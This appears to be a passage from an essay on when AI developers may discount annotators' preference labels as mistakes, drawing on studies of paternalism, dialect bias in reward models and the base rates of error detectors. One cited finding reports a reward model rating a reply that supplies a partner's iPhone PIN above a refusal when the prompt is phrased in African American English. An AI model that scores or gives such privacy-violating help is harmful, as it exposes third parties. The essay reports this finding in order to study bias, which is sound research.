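*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment, because people construct them from their reasons and values, and they change with the context. It proposes that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system help negotiate those standards. On this view, a chatbot should get the quantities in a recipe right because that is part of being a good assistant, even if every annotator picks the faulty version.

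This would simplify the recipe case, because the developer could ask directly which recipe meets the standard for accuracy and would no longer need a theory of what the annotator really wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize current methods for often treating this kind of judgment as a preference that takes everything into account.

Feedback on a business plan is harder, because people would have to agree on how frank a good assistant should be. The majority could ignore the man's view when writing the standard, as easily as they could filter out his labels. But he could at least read the standard and object to it, whereas he would probably never learn about the filter.

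Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, mentions a study in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI. Their rules differed from those of developers. Li recommends involving affected groups, but warns that the results may depend on whether a group has the institutions to take part effectively.

Some developers address paternalism in the standards they publish for their chatbots. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to care about users' long-term well-being while respecting their right to make decisions about their own lives. It describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to point out briefly when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, and then to respect the user's decision.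 Both documents support helping users achieve their goals but caution against replacing those goals.

These rules, though, concern how a chatbot treats its users and don't settle when a developer may discount an annotator's label. When OpenAI first published the Model Spec in 2024, it said it intended to use the document as guidance for people who label data. Annotators who follow such guidance extend the designers' judgment, in Coyne's terms, so a label that breaks the rules is wrong for the designers' purposes even if it isn't a slip.

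### How people use the power to overrule others

Whatever the arguments for correcting other people's choices, it matters how people behave when they get the chance. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism*, gave 303 participants in Cologne the power to limit a stranger's options. One menu looked like this:

| Option | Today | In six months |
|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 |
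| Middle | €2 | €9 |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 |

Participants could remove options before the stranger chose, as long as they left at least one. They gained nothing by removing options, and they could send advice instead. Across four menus, they removed the least patient option 33% of the time and the most patient option 5% of the time. About 38% of participants never removed anything. When participants removed something, they said about two-thirds of the time that the smaller menu was better for the stranger, so they usually meant to help.

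Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that participants were imposing their own ideals on strangers, not protecting them from weaknesses the participants saw in themselves. If people who took money early and regretted it had wanted to spare others the temptation, impatient participants should have been the strictest, but patient participants were stricter. Among those who removed options, the most patient let strangers take about €1 less today than the least patient did (the largest possible difference was €5). Delaying every payment by a week, so that nobody could have money immediately, didn't make participants more lenient.

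Participants also assumed that strangers were like themselves. Among those who removed options, the least patient expected strangers to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient did. As a result, many patient participants underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect (30% of the most patient quarter of this group, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter). Information about the strangers, or about how people usually chose, didn't make participants less likely to assume that others were like them.

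Participants did pay some attention to what strangers wanted. They were stricter with people who said they regretted being impatient than with people who said they were happy being impatient.

This experiment involved money rather than labels, and many people consider patience a virtue. But a developer looking at an odd label also knows little about the person who gave it and has her own idea of a good answer. If she dislikes blunt feedback, she may sincerely believe the man's choice was a mistake. Her company could test for this by asking reviewers to judge some pairs themselves before checking the labels for mistakes. If reviewers on both sides of the preference for blunt or gentle feedback mostly flag choices they disagree with, they are probably imposing their own tastes.

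### Dialects mistaken for errors

Well-meaning teachers and psychologists long mistook the rules of African American English for errors in standard English. In the 1960s, the linguist William Labov showed that speakers who leave out "is", as in "She nice", follow a rule. They can drop it roughly where other speakers can shorten it, as in "She's nice". Neither group does so at the end of "I know how nice she is", a limit that carelessness wouldn't explain.

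Anyone who assumed these speakers were aiming at standard English, when they were following a different grammar, would have wrongly counted every missing "is" as a performance error. Collecting more sentences would have added to the count without correcting the mistake.

Labov's discovery suggests a way to check unusual labels. If the man likes blunt feedback on business plans but wants a gentle tone in a letter of condolence, he is probably applying a standard with its own limits. This isn't conclusive, because slips can follow patterns too, as in the missing-verb illusion. Trying a simpler version helps to distinguish a slip from a standard. English speakers notice the missing verb in a shorter sentence, whereas speakers of African American English accept even the two-word "She nice."

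Reward models may repeat the old mistake about dialects. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and rewrote them in African American English using automatic rules that speakers had helped to check. All 17 reward models they tested then picked the better response less often, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For example, one model scored a refusal higher when the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but scored a response that supplied a PIN higher when the user asked "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

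All 17 models also gave higher scores to responses in standard English than to versions rewritten in African American English, even when the prompt was in African American English. Some of this difference could come from the rewriting, which may have produced sentences nobody would write. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts written or spoken by people, with one version in each dialect. Six models favoured standard English, nine favoured African American English, and two showed no clear preference. These texts came without prompts and were mostly from social media, so they weren't a typical test for a reward model either.

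Yang (2026) found similarly mixed results in *The Dialect Tax*. Ten reward models scored the same correct answers to reasoning problems written in each dialect. Eight gave significantly different scores depending on the dialect, but the differences were small. On average, the models favoured standard English for problems about algorithms and African American English for problems about logic and planning. The evidence suggests that dialect affects reward models' scores, but not that the models always penalise non-standard dialects.

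Yang found a clearer disadvantage when language models solved the problems themselves. Their accuracy was 3.09 percentage points lower when the problems were in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. Accuracy fell less, by between 0.04 and 1.23 points, when the problems contained random typing errors, which are real mistakes, or were translated into other languages.

Neither study tested whether models can detect slips. But developers may use a language model to find biased labels, as Horter and colleagues did, and that model could easily be less accurate for some annotators than for others. For instance, it might misinterpret a conversation in an unfamiliar dialect and flag the annotator's judgment as a mistake.

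### When most flagged labels are good

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the labels it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of labels are slips. The detector catches 80% of the slips but also flags 15% of the good labels. For one group of annotators, whose dialect or manners it handles badly, it flags 30% of the good labels. Out of every 1,000 labels:

| | Most annotators | The misread group |
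|---|---|---|
| Slips flagged | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Good labels flagged | 135 of 900 | 270 of 900 |
| Share of flagged labels that are slips | 80/215 = 37% | 80/350 = 23% |
| Errors after removing flagged labels | 20 of 785 (2.5%) | 20 of 650 (3.1%) |
| Errors after reversing flagged labels | 155 of 1,000 (15.5%) | 290 of 1,000 (29%) |

Most flagged labels are good because the data contains nine times as many good labels as slips. Slips would make up the majority of flagged labels only if the detector flagged fewer than 9% of the good ones.

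Reversing the flagged labels would almost triple the misread group's error rate, because so many of them are good. Removing them would reduce errors for everyone, but would also discard nearly a third of the misread group's good labels. If the group originally supplied 10% of the labels, its share would fall to 8.4%. The loss would be worse if the detector mostly flagged labels that expressed the group's distinctive values, because the remaining labels would then look much like everyone else's.

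### Safeguards

Asking the annotator is the most direct protection. To continue the example, suppose annotators review their flagged labels and withdraw 75% of the slips and 10% of the good labels. If the developer discounts only the withdrawn labels, 82% of those will be slips, up from 37%. In the misread group, the figure will be 69%, up from 23%. She would need to ask about only 215 labels in every 1,000, or 350 in the misread group.

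Bernheim and Rangel point out that when a person decides which of her earlier choices should count, she is making another choice, in circumstances that may distort it too. They give more weight to a person's report that she overlooked or misunderstood something. "Did you notice that this recipe divides by four?" is therefore a better question than "Would you like to change your answer?", provided that the developer mixes in questions about unimportant details, as in the matching experiment.

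Asking people what they want also protects against well-meaning guesses, such as a developer's assumption that speakers of African American English would want a chatbot that talks as they do. Mire and colleagues mention a study in which such speakers rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less desirable and less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

When the annotators are no longer available, the developer can at least keep the original labels. She should store each one with the correction, the reason for it and the method that produced it, so that someone can undo the change if the original turns out to reflect a genuine value. Storage costs very little, but getting people to look at the originals again is harder. One way is to train a second reward model on them and examine the cases where it disagrees with the model trained on the corrected labels.

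The developer should also check whether she is wrongly discounting good labels more often for some groups of annotators than for others. To measure this, she needs to ask a random sample of annotators from each group to reconsider their labels, including ones the detector didn't flag. Comparing the groups' overall flag rates wouldn't show whether the detector is fair, because some groups, such as people who work longer shifts, may really make more mistakes.

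Comparing groups won't protect the man who prefers blunt feedback if the developer hasn't recorded any group he belongs to, so she should also look at what the discounted labels have in common. She may have removed a point of view if most of those labels favour blunt responses, or if the remaining labels are harsher, as happened when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered harm ratings.

Finally, she should demand stronger evidence when people's values differ. Let s be the harm of leaving a slip in the data and h the harm of discounting a good label. If p is the probability that a label is a slip, discounting does more good than harm on average when p × s is greater than (1 − p) × h, which means

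p > h / (h + s)

For recipes, losing a good label may do little harm, because plenty of other annotators also want the right quantities. If h is half of s, the developer should discount a label when it is more than 33% likely to be a slip. In the example, flagged labels from most annotators are 37% likely to be slips, so she should discount them. Flagged labels from the misread group are 23% likely to be slips, so she would need further evidence before discounting those, even though the same detector flagged both.

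For feedback on business plans, the man's label may be one of the few signs that anyone wants a blunt answer. If losing it would be four times as bad as keeping a slip, the threshold rises to 80%. The detector alone falls far short of that for everyone. Even after annotators review their own labels, the figure for the misread group is only 69%, so the developer should leave those labels as they are.
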